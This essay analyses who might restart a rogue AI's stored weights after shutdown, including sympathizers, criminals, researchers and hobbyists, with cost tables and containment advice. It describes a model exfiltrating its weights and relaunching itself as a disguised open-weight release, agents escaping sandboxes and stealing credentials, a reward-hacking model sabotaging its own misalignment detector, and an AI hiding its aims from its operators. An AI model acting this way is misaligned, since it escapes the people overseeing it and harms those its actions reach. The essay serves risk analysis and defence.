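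Most campaigners wanted OpenAI to keep running GPT-4o. By October 2026, 23,930 people had signed a petition to keep it available, while a petition to release its weights for non-commercial research had 472 signatures, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位). Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, found a similar gap in 61,846 posts by 6,270 accounts. Of the posts that made a demand, 42% asked for access to GPT-4o, and 3.5% asked for long-term preservation, open weights or some other way to use it independently. Wu used a language model to classify the posts and had not yet checked how it classified demands against other coders, so these percentages are rough, but the gap between them is very large.

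Demand for GPT-4o's weights has become better organised since the model was retired. In July 2026, a coalition led by an Austrian digital-rights group asked OpenAI to publish the March 2025 version under an open licence, or at least promise not to delete the weights. It argued that OpenAI itself had rated the model as low-risk in cybersecurity, biology and autonomy. In October, a long-standing supporter proposed that OpenAI release the finished model without its training data or methods. OpenAI had not responded, according to QbitAI.

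These are all lawful requests to the owner. Supporters have also cancelled subscriptions, and about thirty held a vigil outside OpenAI's headquarters. QbitAI's history of the campaign mentions no attempt to steal the weights. GPT-4o is not a rogue AI, and people who petition for a retired product might refuse to support a system that had attacked hospitals. But a rogue AI could start out as a popular product and already have admirers when it got out of control.

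Some people who lose an AI companion try to rebuild it elsewhere. Lai describes an earlier study of users of Soulmate, a companion app that closed down. Those who thought of their companion as portable tried to "reincarnate" it on another service, while those who thought it was bound to the app mourned it as dead. In *GPT4o*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user describes building an app with permanent memory, in which the AI manages its own older memories in attached files, and asks OpenAI for a snapshot of the latest GPT-4o model. Unlike someone who steals weights from a developer, this user has the records and scaffolding for a restart but lacks the weights.

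Many of GPT-4o's supporters deny that any other model is a real substitute. Among the posts in Wu's collection that gave a reason for keeping it, 28% cited the lack of an equivalent alternative. People who feel this way about a rogue AI would want its own stored weights, and perhaps one specific version of them. Attached users have no use for the original weights if they can move their companion to another model and are happy with the result.

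A developer can weaken this motive by promising to keep the weights. In November 2025, Anthropic promised that for as long as the company exists, it would preserve the weights of every model it had publicly released. CivAI calls this wise, partly because it prevents desperate efforts to save a model. After a rogue AI is shut down, a similar promise might reassure sympathizers that the AI had not been destroyed, but the developer would then have to guard the stored copy indefinitely.

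### Autonomous AI as a principle

Some people want AI systems to run without human control, and at least one has published software for this purpose. CryptoRank reports that on February 17, 2026, the developer Sigil Wen announced Automaton, which he described as the first AI able to pay its own costs, improve itself and copy itself without human involvement. In the project's public code repository, Wen defines an automaton as a continuously running agent that needs no human operator, and adds, "If it cannot pay, it stops existing." A successful agent can create others and give each a wallet with some starting money, after which they must earn their own. MEXC reports that more than 18,000 agents were registered within days, although registration does not show that an agent earned anything.

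Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, replied to Wen, "Bro, this is wrong," according to EtherWorld's *Vitalik Pushes Back on “Sovereign AI” as Web4 Essay Sparks Debate*. As CryptoRank summarises it, he objected that the project takes humans out of the feedback loop, and that AI should give people more power. When people have to approve or pay for what a system does, they can correct it along the way, but an agent that supports itself can keep doing something harmful as long as that brings in money. COAI Research's *Position* also discusses Automaton as a step towards gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence little by little.

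*Personality Self-Replicators*, a 2026 essay on agents that copy themselves, reports that Buterin's criticism had no effect. It describes Automaton as an agent that consists of a few small text files and uses a model running elsewhere. Such an agent can copy itself without copying any weights, so Automaton is not an example of restarting a stored model. But Wen has already made the choice that a sympathizer with a rogue AI's weights would face, and he has the skills to act on it. He has also bought servers for his agents to rent. If services like this succeed, a restarted AI would more easily find somewhere to run.

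Money may be a motive here as well as principle. Traders briefly pushed the value of a token named after the project above $11 million, and its creators claimed to pass part of the trading fees on to Wen. *Personality Self-Replicators* lists persuasion, money and misguided ideology as reasons people might help agents persist. Even the helper may find it hard to tell these motives apart.

A few people favour AI eventually taking over from humanity. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward), argued in a 2023 talk called *AI Succession* that people should prepare for this and not resist it. This view about the long-term future does not commit anyone to helping a particular system escape. Someone who wanted capable successors would probably rather build a better AI than revive one that humans had already defeated. Still, the risk of humans losing control is less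 likely to deter someone who welcomes that outcome from running the stored weights.

### Why opinion surveys say little about restarters

Belief in AI sentience is far more common than any of this activity. In a representative US survey from 2023, one in five adults believed that some AI systems were already sentient, and 38% supported giving sentient AI legal rights (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025, *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*). These figures predate the spiral personas and the GPT-4o campaign, so current ones may be quite different.

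Supporting legal rights for sentient AI does not make these respondents potential restarters. In the same survey, 69% supported a ban on sentient AI, so at least some respondents must have favoured both legal rights for such systems and a law against building them. These views are consistent, just as a person can want prisoners to be treated humanely and still want them kept locked up. Agreeing with a statement about rights is also free and safe, whereas running a dangerous AI costs money and could lead to prison.

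Surveys also can't detect very rare behaviour. One in five American adults is roughly 50 million people. If one in a million of them would actually restart a rogue AI, that would be 50 people, and a survey of a few thousand respondents would almost certainly miss all of them. Since one person is enough to restart it, average opinion matters much less than whether any of those 50 can obtain the weights.

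### From sympathy to a restart

As far as the reports show, none of the sympathizers described here had the weights of the system they cared about. Some of the developer's employees might have access to them, but they are few, and the developer knows who they are. A rogue AI could also send copies of its weights to admirers while still running, perhaps with its notes and any encryption keys, which would make them better equipped than most thieves. The spiral personas show that some people will store files for an AI and pass them on. After a shutdown, investigators would have good reason to look at the people the AI had been talking to most.

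Lack of skill would probably not stop a determined sympathizer. James works in technology, but he relied on ChatGPT's instructions at every step, and coding agents have improved a lot since 2025. If a commercial chatbot refused to help, he could use an open-weight model on his own computer.

Money is a bigger obstacle for one person than for a group. Running a 5-trillion-parameter model costs $1.1 million a year, which is less than $50 each if split among the 23,930 people who signed the petition to keep GPT-4o, or about $2,400 each among the 472 who signed the petition for its weights. Some devoted supporters could afford even the larger amount. But a group that collects a million dollars and rents two dozen accelerators is hard to hide, and payment companies and cloud providers could cut it off. One person can run a small model at home on a good gaming computer, so sympathizers are most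 likely to succeed in secret with less capable systems.

They would also have to persist after the AI had become known as dangerous. Reports about GPT-4o suggest that some might. From August 2025, families began suing OpenAI over the model, and seven more lawsuits in November accused it of emotionally manipulating users in long conversations. The campaign was still making new proposals eleven months later. The campaigners could reply that the allegations were unproven and that the model had helped many people. A rogue AI that had emptied bank accounts or shut down a power grid would be much harder to defend.

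But sympathizers would first have to believe that it had done so, and the news would come largely from the developer and the government. GPT-4o's supporters already distrust OpenAI. The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) calls the model's retirement a "calculated breach of trust", and 13% of the posts with demands in Wu's collection objected to portrayals of users as, for instance, addicted or delusional. People who feel insulted may dismiss an official warning as another smear. Former sympathizers might be more persuasive. James had been hiding his project from OpenAI and his wife, and he gave it up after reading about a stranger who had been through the same thing.

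## People who would run a rogue AI for money or because it is useful

Someone could also run a rogue AI without caring about it, because it is useful or makes money. A person who found its weights on a hijacked server would have a valuable model that someone else had paid to train. Training such a model is very expensive. RAND cites costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, though both figures are long outdated. Running a finished model is cheap by comparison. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, put the cost at less than half a cent per 1,000 tokens in Rodriguez and Harris's *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models* (2024), a podcast interview.

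Without the file, the scavenger would pay a company for access to its model or download an open-weight model, which is also free, rather than spend $200 million on training. The file is worth only what it saves or earns compared with paying for access or using an open-weight model.

### What the file saves

Renting the 24 H200s that a 5-trillion-parameter model needs costs about $1.1 million a year at the Nebius rate. In *Powerful AIs might escape containment by releasing themselves as open-weight models*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke guesses that Claude Mythos needs twenty or thirty B300s, a newer Nvidia accelerator. Those would cost $1.9 to $2.9 million a year at $10.85 an hour each, the late-November rental price that EconoTimes reports.

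Now suppose the scavenger wants an agent that writes 100 tokens a second, day and night, or about 3.2 billion a year. Commercial prices vary a lot, so the table uses three, with Nevo's half a cent per 1,000 tokens in the middle. The last two columns show how many such agents it would take for buying tokens to cost as much as renting the hardware.

| Price per million tokens | Yearly bill for one agent | Agents needed to match $1.1 million | Agents needed to match $2.9 million |
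|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $3,150 | about 360 | about 900 |
| $5 | $15,800 | about 72 | about 180 |
| $25 | $78,800 | about 14 | about 36 |

Providers also charge for the text an agent reads, so the real bill could be several times higher and the break-even numbers lower. Even ten times the bill at the highest price would be below $1.1 million for one agent. The gap is large because an accelerator can serve many requests at once with each pass through the weights. A provider with millions of customers keeps its machines busy, while a scavenger with one agent pays for the same machines and leaves them mostly idle.

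An organisation with hundreds of busy agents might save money by running the rogue AI's weights itself, since commercial prices also have to cover training and profit. But it could make the same saving with an open-weight model. The 122-billion-parameter Qwen model, for example, runs on two H100s. Renting them for a year would cost about $48,000 at the hourly price of $2.74 per H100 that customers were paying in October, according to EconoTimes.

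Price trends did not favour scavengers either. Phillips (2026) reports in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that token prices and GPU rents moved in opposite directions over the year. Rents had risen, so tokens presumably got cheaper. Signs of a turn appeared in late November, when The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply.

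Someone who already owns idle accelerators, such as a company with unsold servers, could run a very large model for little more than the cost of electricity. At full power, 24 H200s use about 147,000 kilowatt-hours a year, which costs roughly $15,000 at ten cents per kilowatt-hour, before cooling. The owner would still need a reason to choose a rogue AI over an open-weight model that they could run legally on the same machines.

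### Selling access to the public

Someone with the file could try to make money by selling access over the internet, as OpenAI does with its own models. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a post he describes as hastily written, Dave Banerjee argues that this wouldn't be profitable because even a state such as Russia lacks the GPUs and economies of scale to match OpenAI's prices. Customers would buy the same model from OpenAI for less.

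Banerjee allows an exception for a stolen model that is not yet on sale and performs better for its price than any model that is. Even then, he expects the company to release its best model and undercut the thief, although he wonders in a footnote whether bureaucracy would slow it down.

This answer is weaker when the stolen model is a rogue AI. A company that has just shut down a model because it was out of control is very unlikely to start selling it again soon afterwards. If nothing else on the market were as good, the thief would have no competition until the developer or a rival released a safer model of similar quality. The exception therefore matters more for rogue AIs than for other stolen models, at least for some months.

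A public service would be easy to find, though. Banerjee suggests that a developer could train a model to react to a secret passphrase, then type the passphrase into a suspicious service to see whether it is running the stolen weights. This works only if the developer trained the model this way before the theft. Investigators who identified the service could then go to its cloud provider and payment company, so the business would suit only a seller the authorities could not reach.

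### Crime, secret use and resale

People have more reason to run stored weights when they can't openly buy what they want. RAND sorts attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, by the resources behind a single operation. The classes describe who could steal weights, but their budgets also give a rough idea of who could afford to run them. The last column shows how long each budget would pay for 24 H200s at $130 an hour.

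| Class | Typical attacker | People | Budget | Time on 24 H200s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur working for several days | One | Up to $1,000 | 8 hours |
| OC2 | Professional working for several weeks | One | Up to $10,000 | 3 days |
| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicate, or an insider | Dozens in a syndicate | Up to $1 million | 10 months |
| OC4 | Leading state agency, routine operation | Hundreds | Up to $10 million | Almost 9 years |
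| OC5 | Leading state agency, top-priority operation | Possibly thousands | About $1 billion | About 880 years |

If copies of a rogue AI were scattered across many disks, an amateur might get one without breaking into a developer's network. That amateur could afford to run a very large model for one working day. A syndicate could run it for most of a year if it spent its whole budget on hardware. Only states could run it indefinitely without earning anything from it.

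Criminals have a reason to want their own model because commercial providers block many of their requests and close their accounts. As Nevo points out, nobody monitors a model that its user runs privately, and the user can train away its refusals. In 2026 the Chinese developer Zhipu released a model that US government testers identified as the most capable open-weight model for hacking. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, estimates that removing the model's safeguards costs a few thousand dollars in computing.

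Criminals use whatever AI they can get. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding money not to publish it, used Claude to speed up their break-ins. They also stole AI access keys from a victim's software suppliers and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations, with the usage billed to someone else. Other criminals use open models. The House committees cite public reports that whoever breached several large South Korean banks in September and October used a freely available Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

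This evidence doesn't show which option criminals prefer, because Anthropic sees only the people who use Claude, and someone who runs an open model on their own machine leaves no record with any provider. It does show that these criminals had not switched to open models despite Anthropic's safeguards and the risk of losing access, which they eventually lost. They may have found Claude better or more convenient. Running a stolen model of several terabytes on two dozen accelerators would be a lot of extra work for such people.

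A rogue AI would be worth that work if it could do something profitable that commercial models refuse to do and open models can't. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with Mythos or Fable, its strongest models, and says safeguards greatly reduce their ability to do harmful hacking tasks. A copy of a comparable model without those safeguards could be valuable to a criminal, but perhaps not for long. In September 2026, an American developer reported that Zhipu's model could build complete software exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

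Nevo argues that a model stays just as valuable to someone who wants to do harm when better models appear, because it can still do whatever made it dangerous. That is true, and it matters to whoever guards the stored weights. But a criminal choosing between two models that can do the same job has little reason to pick the one the police are looking for.

States and companies might run the model in secret for research. Banerjee sees some value in stealing an unreleased model if it greatly speeds up AI development, for example by making research five times faster. A state could run it on its own hardware without having to rent servers or worry about the police. A rival company could use it to generate training data for its own model, a practice called distillation, and then delete the weights. American officials already accuse Chinese developers of distilling American models through disguised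 accounts. A White House official said in July 2026 that Moonshot, one of these developers, may have run a covert platform to do this, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation into Security Risks* (2026).

People using the model in secret would want to keep it to themselves, so they would have a reason to run it on a closed network where it can't copy itself elsewhere. They are therefore less worrying than a sympathizer who gives the AI a wallet and an internet connection. But an agency that wanted the AI for hacking would eventually have to connect it to the internet, and the AI would be working with people who had asked it to break into other computers.

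Finally, a holder could sell the file. Banerjee suggests that a state might pay more than $100 million for a frontier model, but doubts that the weights are worth that much. Open-weight models may be only a couple of months behind, and the buyer couldn't make money by selling public access to the model and would learn little from the weights alone about how to train the next one. He also assumes that only countries racing to build advanced AI would be interested.

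The file would be even harder to sell after a rogue AI had spread. Because copying leaves no trace, a seller can't prove that nobody else has the weights or convincingly promise not to sell them again. If hundreds of copies were in circulation, a buyer could look for a cheaper one. The price would be highest when there were very few copies, for example if the developer kept the only ones under guard, as OpenAI did with its research model in July. A buyer might then try to bribe an employee. Nevo calculates that if 50 employees can read the weights and each has a 98% chance of not stealing them, the chance that none of them does is only about 37%, assuming they decide independently. Nevo adds that recruiters rarely ask people to betray their values. They might tell someone who believes AI should be open that the weights are going to an organisation that shares this belief, so a sympathizer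 could end up working for a profit-seeker without knowing it.

A careful buyer would also want to see the model work before paying, so even a sale that fell through could involve a short restart.

### A model that spreads by being useful

All of these people know that they have a stolen or forbidden model, but Goedecke describes how a model could get businesses to run it without telling them what it is. He argues that a frontier model needs too much hardware to hide in a data centre it has broken into, so it would do better if people wanted to pay for that hardware. Hosting companies such as Together and Fireworks rush to offer strong new open-weight models, which can attract tens of millions of users.

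In Goedecke's scenario, a model being tested at an AI lab concludes that it would be better off outside. It gets access to its own weights, uploads them and announces a new model from an invented company, perhaps with a website and a social media account. Hosting companies start running it and users connect it to their agents. By the time the lab recognises its model, the weights are public, and if the United States bans them, someone will host them in another country. Goedecke compares a model working as a good coding agent to a person holding down a job, because people will pay to keep the model running.

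Goedecke thinks getting hold of the weights is probably the hardest part. The July agents' access to OpenAI's own cloud makes it less far-fetched that a model could do this, though none is known to have done so. Anyone holding a stored copy already has the weights and could upload them under a new name for money, for attention or because the AI had asked them to before the shutdown.

The disguise might work for a while. Goedecke notes that few people had heard of DeepSeek before it released its first model, and many start-ups work in secret. Companies also build products on other developers' models under new names. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026) says that the coding company Cursor's Composer 2 was reportedly built on a Moonshot model. But after a widely reported shutdown, an excellent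 model from an unknown company would immediately attract suspicion. The original developer could compare its size, structure and answers with those of the missing model. Goedecke expects the lab to recognize its model before too long. If the model were a known rogue AI, that might happen within days.

Hosts would probably take up the model if it was good enough. This is the best-supported part of the scenario, because they already do so with every strong open-weight release. But a model that was the best available at shutdown may be unremarkable two years later, and then hosts will be in no hurry to run it, whether or not it is disguised.

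The weakest step in Goedecke's argument is the claim that the model would then be free for all intents and purposes. Each copy would run on a machine that a hosting company controls and can switch off. The copies would not remember the escape, as Goedecke acknowledges, and many would only answer coding questions. A model that depends on hosts and customers has not re-established itself, but it would have thousands of opportunities to do so, because some users would give it tools, passwords and long-running tasks. Goedecke is right that nobody could recall the file, but running copies could be shut down, and how many were shut down after a warning would depend on the companies using them.

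### How buyers respond to warnings

American companies' use of Chinese models gives some idea of how companies would respond to a useful rogue AI. The Chinese models are ordinary products that their developers publish openly and American companies may legally use, and nobody suggests that they are rogue. But American officials have repeatedly warned against them. In *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, an article for The Record, Smalley (2026) reports the House committees' finding that both start-ups and Fortune 500 companies adopt these models because they work well and are cheap and easy to customise.

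Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models that handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Neither company has paid the models' developers. Mark Montgomery, a security expert whom Smalley quotes, expects companies to "ignore security and safety issues in pursuit of a lower front end cost".

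That is too harsh on the companies. Airbnb runs its Qwen models on servers in the United States, and the committees accept that this substantially reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China. The companies appear to have weighed immediate savings against a warning about a distant risk that falls partly on the country, and reduced the part that affected them directly. The committees are also advocates, since they want the government to support American open-weight models.

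A warning about a rogue AI would be different because it would concern a system that had already attacked someone, and it would probably come with a legal ban. Airbnb would have little to gain from ignoring such a warning, since Qwen meets its needs. The Chinese case therefore suggests that a vague or disputed warning would do little to reduce the use of a cheap, good model, but not that large companies would knowingly run a rogue AI.

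It also suggests that removal would be slow even where companies cooperated. DoorDash estimated that it could take six months to replace one Chinese model built into a larger system. The committees point out that a model can pass into other products under a new name, so a company may not know it is using a Chinese one. They recommend a standard for tracing where models come from and a list of the AI components in each product. Both would also help find a disguised rogue AI.

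### Why this model, and whether its operator would notice

People have a financial reason to run a particular rogue AI only if it can do valuable work that they can't get another model to do for less. This is most likely soon after a shutdown, when the AI may still be better than anything on sale, and for work that commercial providers refuse. Running it also makes more financial sense for an operator who already has the hardware or has enough work to keep the machines constantly busy. For most other people, it wouldn't be worth the cost, even though the weights are free.

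An operator who wants a tool would not want an AI with aims of its own, but might not notice them, because most operators mainly check whether the work gets done. If the AI did good work and spent 5% of its computing on its own projects, the loss on a $1.1 million cluster would be about $57,000 a year. B200 and B300 rents moved by about 5% in the last week of November alone.

Criminals may supervise their agents especially badly. In the operations Anthropic describes, people set the targets and reviewed the stolen data, while AI agents did much of the work in between. One suspected ShinyHunters affiliate left their own server's address and several passwords exposed. Someone that careless would probably not notice if an agent kept a few stolen passwords for later. Skilled and well-funded operators can also miss things, as OpenAI did in July.

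An operator who noticed that the AI had its own aims might tolerate them if they only hurt other people. A ransomware gang would have little objection to an AI that was hostile to hospitals, but it would object if the AI took a share of the ransom or copied itself to other machines. The copies would attract the police and might end up working for a rival. A profit-seeker therefore has a selfish reason to prevent the AI from re-establishing itself, unlike a sympathizer, who may want that to happen. But the AI also has a reason to hide such plans and work reliably for as long as it needs someone to pay for its computing power.

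## People who would run a rogue AI out of curiosity or without knowing

A person who only wants to see what a rogue AI does needs to run it only for an afternoon. Twenty-four H200s can run a 5-trillion-parameter model, and renting them for ten hours cost about $1,300 at the Nebius rate. A university lab, a few friends or someone with a popular video channel could pay that. The cost of running the AI for a year would stop many sympathizers and profit-seekers, but few people who are only curious. Other people would restart the AI by accident, because they mistook its weights for those of an ordinary model.

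### Researchers who want to study it

Safety researchers need examples of misaligned models, which pursue something other than what their developers intended. Real examples are rare and hard to recognise, so researchers also train their own. In 2026 Anthropic used reinforcement learning to train a model in the class of Opus, its line of large models, on many of Anthropic's real training tasks where cheating was possible. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Deliberately Trained an Extremely Misaligned, Reward-Seeking AI*, reports that the company considers the result, "Hacker-Opus", a plausible stand-in for what ordinary training might have produced without its efforts to prevent and detect cheating.

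In simulated tests, Hacker-Opus broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials, and attacked internal and outside systems to get an answer key. These attacks closely resemble what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face in July, except that Hacker-Opus attacked only stand-ins for real systems, so the simulation helped confine it. It was also willing to tamper with the function that computed its reward, and it gave advice on building bioweapons when a researcher asked. Anthropic does not normally publish weights, and there is no sign that it released these.

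Researchers can use such models to check whether safety tests work. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of the audit that Anthropic performs before it releases a model. A human working with an automated auditing agent identified all three models that had been trained to sabotage the company and did not flag two harmless ones. But the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing. A rogue AI that had passed its developer's real audits would be a much harder test, and researchers would know it was realistic.

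A captured model could also help explain how the escape happened. Researchers could rerun it in the situation that preceded the escape, without the old notes, to see whether training had produced the behaviour or something in the notes had set it off. They might also learn where to search for other copies by giving the model an imitation network and watching where it tries to store its weights.

Researchers studying a rogue AI can compare its stored weights with an earlier checkpoint to see what changed. But they have to run the model to find out what it computes when it reads a particular sentence, because the intermediate results exist only during inference. Asking it questions in a chat window may not be enough. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes an earlier Anthropic model that had learned to cheat. After standard corrective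 training, it behaved well in conversation but remained misaligned in programming work. A thorough study therefore needs to give the model files, tools and something that looks like a network, which an escape also requires.

Even well-funded laboratories have had accidents when testing models. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Mythos model had broken out of a sandbox and sent a message, as a researcher had challenged it to do, and had gained internet access without permission. In late July, according to Tangermann, the company reported that Claude had hacked three organisations' systems during testing. Anthropic did not consider its earlier cheating models dangerous, because standard safety evaluations could still detect their behaviour, but it warned that this could change as models become more capable, according to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*. Researchers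 running a known rogue AI would have to assume that those evaluations could no longer detect its behaviour.

Running a rogue AI counts as study rather than revival if the researcher can end the run at any time and gives the model nothing it could use to carry on alone. The machine should have no network hardware. A filtered connection is not enough, since OpenAI's agents got out through an internal server meant to supply software packages. Any passwords and money in the tests should be fake, and the researchers should remove real wallet keys from the model's old notes before it reads them. Results should leave the room as text that nobody executes. When the experiment ends, the team should wipe the memory and account for every copy of the weights.

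The team also shouldn't let the model work on its own investigation. When Anthropic's researchers asked the model The Decoder described to help write code for the safety study, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment.

These precautions are expensive. Rented cloud servers are always on a network, so a laboratory needs two dozen accelerators of its own to study a very large model in isolation. Academics without such a cluster would be tempted to rent one and rely on software barriers.

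They could instead send their experiments to one well-guarded site. If each team that holds a copy had a 1% chance per year of letting it out, one team would have about a 10% chance of an accident over ten years, and twenty independent teams would have about an 87% chance of at least one. The developer probably still has the weights and the training records, so it could host the work, as OpenAI could under the conditions it set for its July models. But a developer has an interest in what the study finds. An independent institute with a single guarded copy would avoid that problem without giving the file to twenty laboratories.

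Researchers who share weights have few ways to control how others use them. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) describes removing refusals from ten open-weight models. For one of them, OLMo-2-32B, the author had found no public version without refusals, and so put the altered versions behind a gate on Hugging Face. Users must log in and share contact details to get them, but approval is automatic. The author acknowledges that this records who obtains the weights without limiting who can. Such records would help investigators after a rogue AI had reappeared, but would not stop anyone from restarting it.

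### Hobbyists and pranksters

On February 24, 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, and offered the weights only to researchers who applied. About a week later, someone posted a download link on the forum 4chan. On March 10, the programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, a free program that ran the smallest version on a MacBook by rounding its weights to four bits. Within days, other people had it working on a phone and, very slowly, on a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a credit card.

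People were running LLaMA on laptops about a week after its weights leaked, and anyone can now download the software to do this. If a rogue AI had a common architecture and was small enough for a home computer, hobbyists could run it as soon as they had downloaded it. Most of the people who ran LLaMA wanted a language model to tinker with and had no reason to think it was dangerous.

In late March 2023, a developer released Auto-GPT, scaffolding that let OpenAI's models work towards a goal in a loop. Within about a week, someone had used it to set up ChaosGPT, an agent with the goals of destroying humanity, establishing global dominance and attaining immortality, and had posted a video of it on YouTube. The agent searched the web for the most destructive weapons, read about the Tsar Bomba, the largest nuclear bomb ever tested, and posted about it on Twitter. It also tried to recruit another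 AI agent, which declined. Twitter suspended ChaosGPT's account later in April.

ChaosGPT did no harm because the models of 2023 were not capable of any. It also ran on OpenAI's servers, so the company could have cut it off. Neither limit would apply to someone who ran a rogue AI's weights on their own machine in 2026. ChaosGPT's creator might not have done that. They may have gone ahead only because they could see that the agent was harmless, and people who try such stunts don't usually expect them to work. But they created ChaosGPT within days of Auto-GPT's release, and a leaked rogue AI would attract far more attention than Auto-GPT did.

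### Altered models and how often people download them

A larger group of hobbyists alters open-weight models so that they stop refusing requests. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original models of this kind published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026, and 8,164 copies that other users had compressed or converted to run on home computers. These are counts of repositories, some of which hold the same weights. A language model sorted them without human checks, so the true totals could differ somewhat.

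The work used to require some knowledge of how models work internally. In November 2025 a free program called Heretic reduced it to a single command, and the number of new originals rose from about 89 a month to about 338. Of the more than 1,000 people and groups who made these models, 61% published only one, which suggests experimentation more than a campaign.

*Consiglieres in the Shadow*, a study from August 2025, identified 11,598 models without refusals and put their average at 15,461 downloads each, or about 179 million altogether. The average is misleading because downloads varied so widely. The tenth most downloaded model had about 2.6 million, so the top ten must have had at least 25 million between them, a seventh of the total. A more recent Hugging Face listing also shows a wide spread, with 437,000 downloads for one altered version of a small Gemma 4 model and about 5,000 for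 an altered version of a larger one. Another altered version of the small model had 202, according to a second Hugging Face listing.

Most of these users are probably not looking for danger. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that use such models, and classed a quarter of them as explicitly malicious. The largest category was general chatbots. People who write crime fiction or test their own company's security also run into refusals. These figures show that many people will download a model from a stranger who has deliberately removed its safeguards, and that hundreds will publish one themselves, so a warning label on a file would not deter all of them.

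### A notorious file and an obscure one

Downloads of ordinary models are just as uneven. By mid-2026, 85.6% of the models on Hugging Face had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, while 1.5% of repositories accounted for 99.2% of all downloads, according to the analyst firm theCUBE Research. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that 2,875 models made up 49.6% of downloads between June 2020 and August 2025.

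*Discovering Hidden Gems in Model Repositories* (Kahana, Horwitz and Hoshen, 2026) reports that 0.0015% of models take 95% of downloads. On a platform with two million models, that would be only 30 models, which is hard to reconcile with the other counts. A fraction of 0.0015 (0.15%), or about 3,000 models, would fit them much better. The paper also reports that over 90% of models get 15 downloads a month or fewer.

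Download counts are also a poor measure of how often a model is run. *The ATOM Report* (2026) notes that bots and automated tests inflate the counts, especially for small models, while a company that downloads a model once may use it on a thousand servers. For the least popular models the inflation probably matters more, so 15 downloads a month may mean that no one is using the model. Most stored models are therefore hardly ever run, while a few run constantly.

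If a rogue AI's weights leaked publicly, they would be famous from the start. Fame can affect downloads far more than quality does, as one set of altered Gemma 4 models illustrates. According to *Gemma4 e4b abliterlitics*, an analysis posted on Hugging Face, a version called obliteratus had about two million downloads, 36 times as many as the runner-up, although the alteration had damaged its abilities more than in any other version tested. The analysis attributes this to a story that an AI agent had built it autonomously, and to promotion by Pliny the Prompter, who is well known for getting around models' safeguards. An AI's escape would make a better story than an agent building a model.

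Curiosity about a rogue AI might not last. *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* (2025) fits total downloads of DeepSeek's models with a curve that rises steeply after release and flattens after several weeks. theCUBE Research compared the 25 most-liked models of 2026 with the 25 most-downloaded and found only one on both lists, so attention often doesn't lead to regular use. Many people would therefore probably run a notorious model briefly in its first weeks, some much more carefully than others. Most would ask it a few questions and move on. The danger comes from the few who would connect it to tools and the internet to make the demonstration more exciting, as the ChaosGPT creator did.

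A rogue AI's size would keep many of them from running it. Among models of known size, those with more than 100 billion parameters account for 1% of all downloads, and those with under one billion account for 83%, according to *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), an article by the Chinese news outlet 华尔街见闻 on a Hugging Face report. Many hobbyists wait for someone else to compress a large model before they run it. 10a Labs attributes 52% of the compressed copies of altered models to three accounts, one of which takes requests from the public. If the people behind those accounts declined to compress a rogue AI, fewer people could run it at home, at least until someone else took over the job.

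Removing the original upload would achieve less once people have copied it. One of the three accounts disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs collected its data, and the company says that copies of the account's 936 models persist elsewhere. The first few days matter most for a famous file, because each download creates another copy that nobody can take back.

If someone uploaded a rogue AI's weights under a dull name with no description, probably no human would use them for years. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that only 66,909 of 967,002 models that were at least six months old and larger than about 300 megabytes had two or more likes. The popular ones tended to have long descriptions and plenty of example code, which someone hiding a file can leave out. A copy on a private disk is even more obscure, since nobody can come across it in a search.

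But obscurity may offer less protection in future, because people are building tools to find good models that others have overlooked. Kahana and colleagues tested more than 2,000 models derived from four popular small ones and found rarely downloaded versions that clearly beat the famous originals. One raised a Llama model's score on a set of mathematics problems from 83.2% to 96.0%. They then designed a search that needs only about 50 questions per model to pick out one of the best three in a family. A disguised rogue AI would stand out in such a search if it was much more capable than the other models in its family. The search would be brief and fairly harmless, since the model would only answer test questions, but the risk would grow if someone then adopted the model and gave it work to do.

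### People who do not know what they are running

That user would be restarting a rogue AI without knowing it, and could heed a warning only after using some check to find out what the file was. The checks that could identify it depend on how the user got the file.

Someone could run a rogue AI without knowing it if the uploader had renamed the copy. For example, a student who needs a coding model might find one with good scores and an unfamiliar name, and load it into an agent with access to the student's email. If the uploader changed only the name, the hosting platform could catch the copy by comparing its hash with a published list of hashes of the rogue AI's files. Publishing this list is safe because nobody can reconstruct the weights from it.

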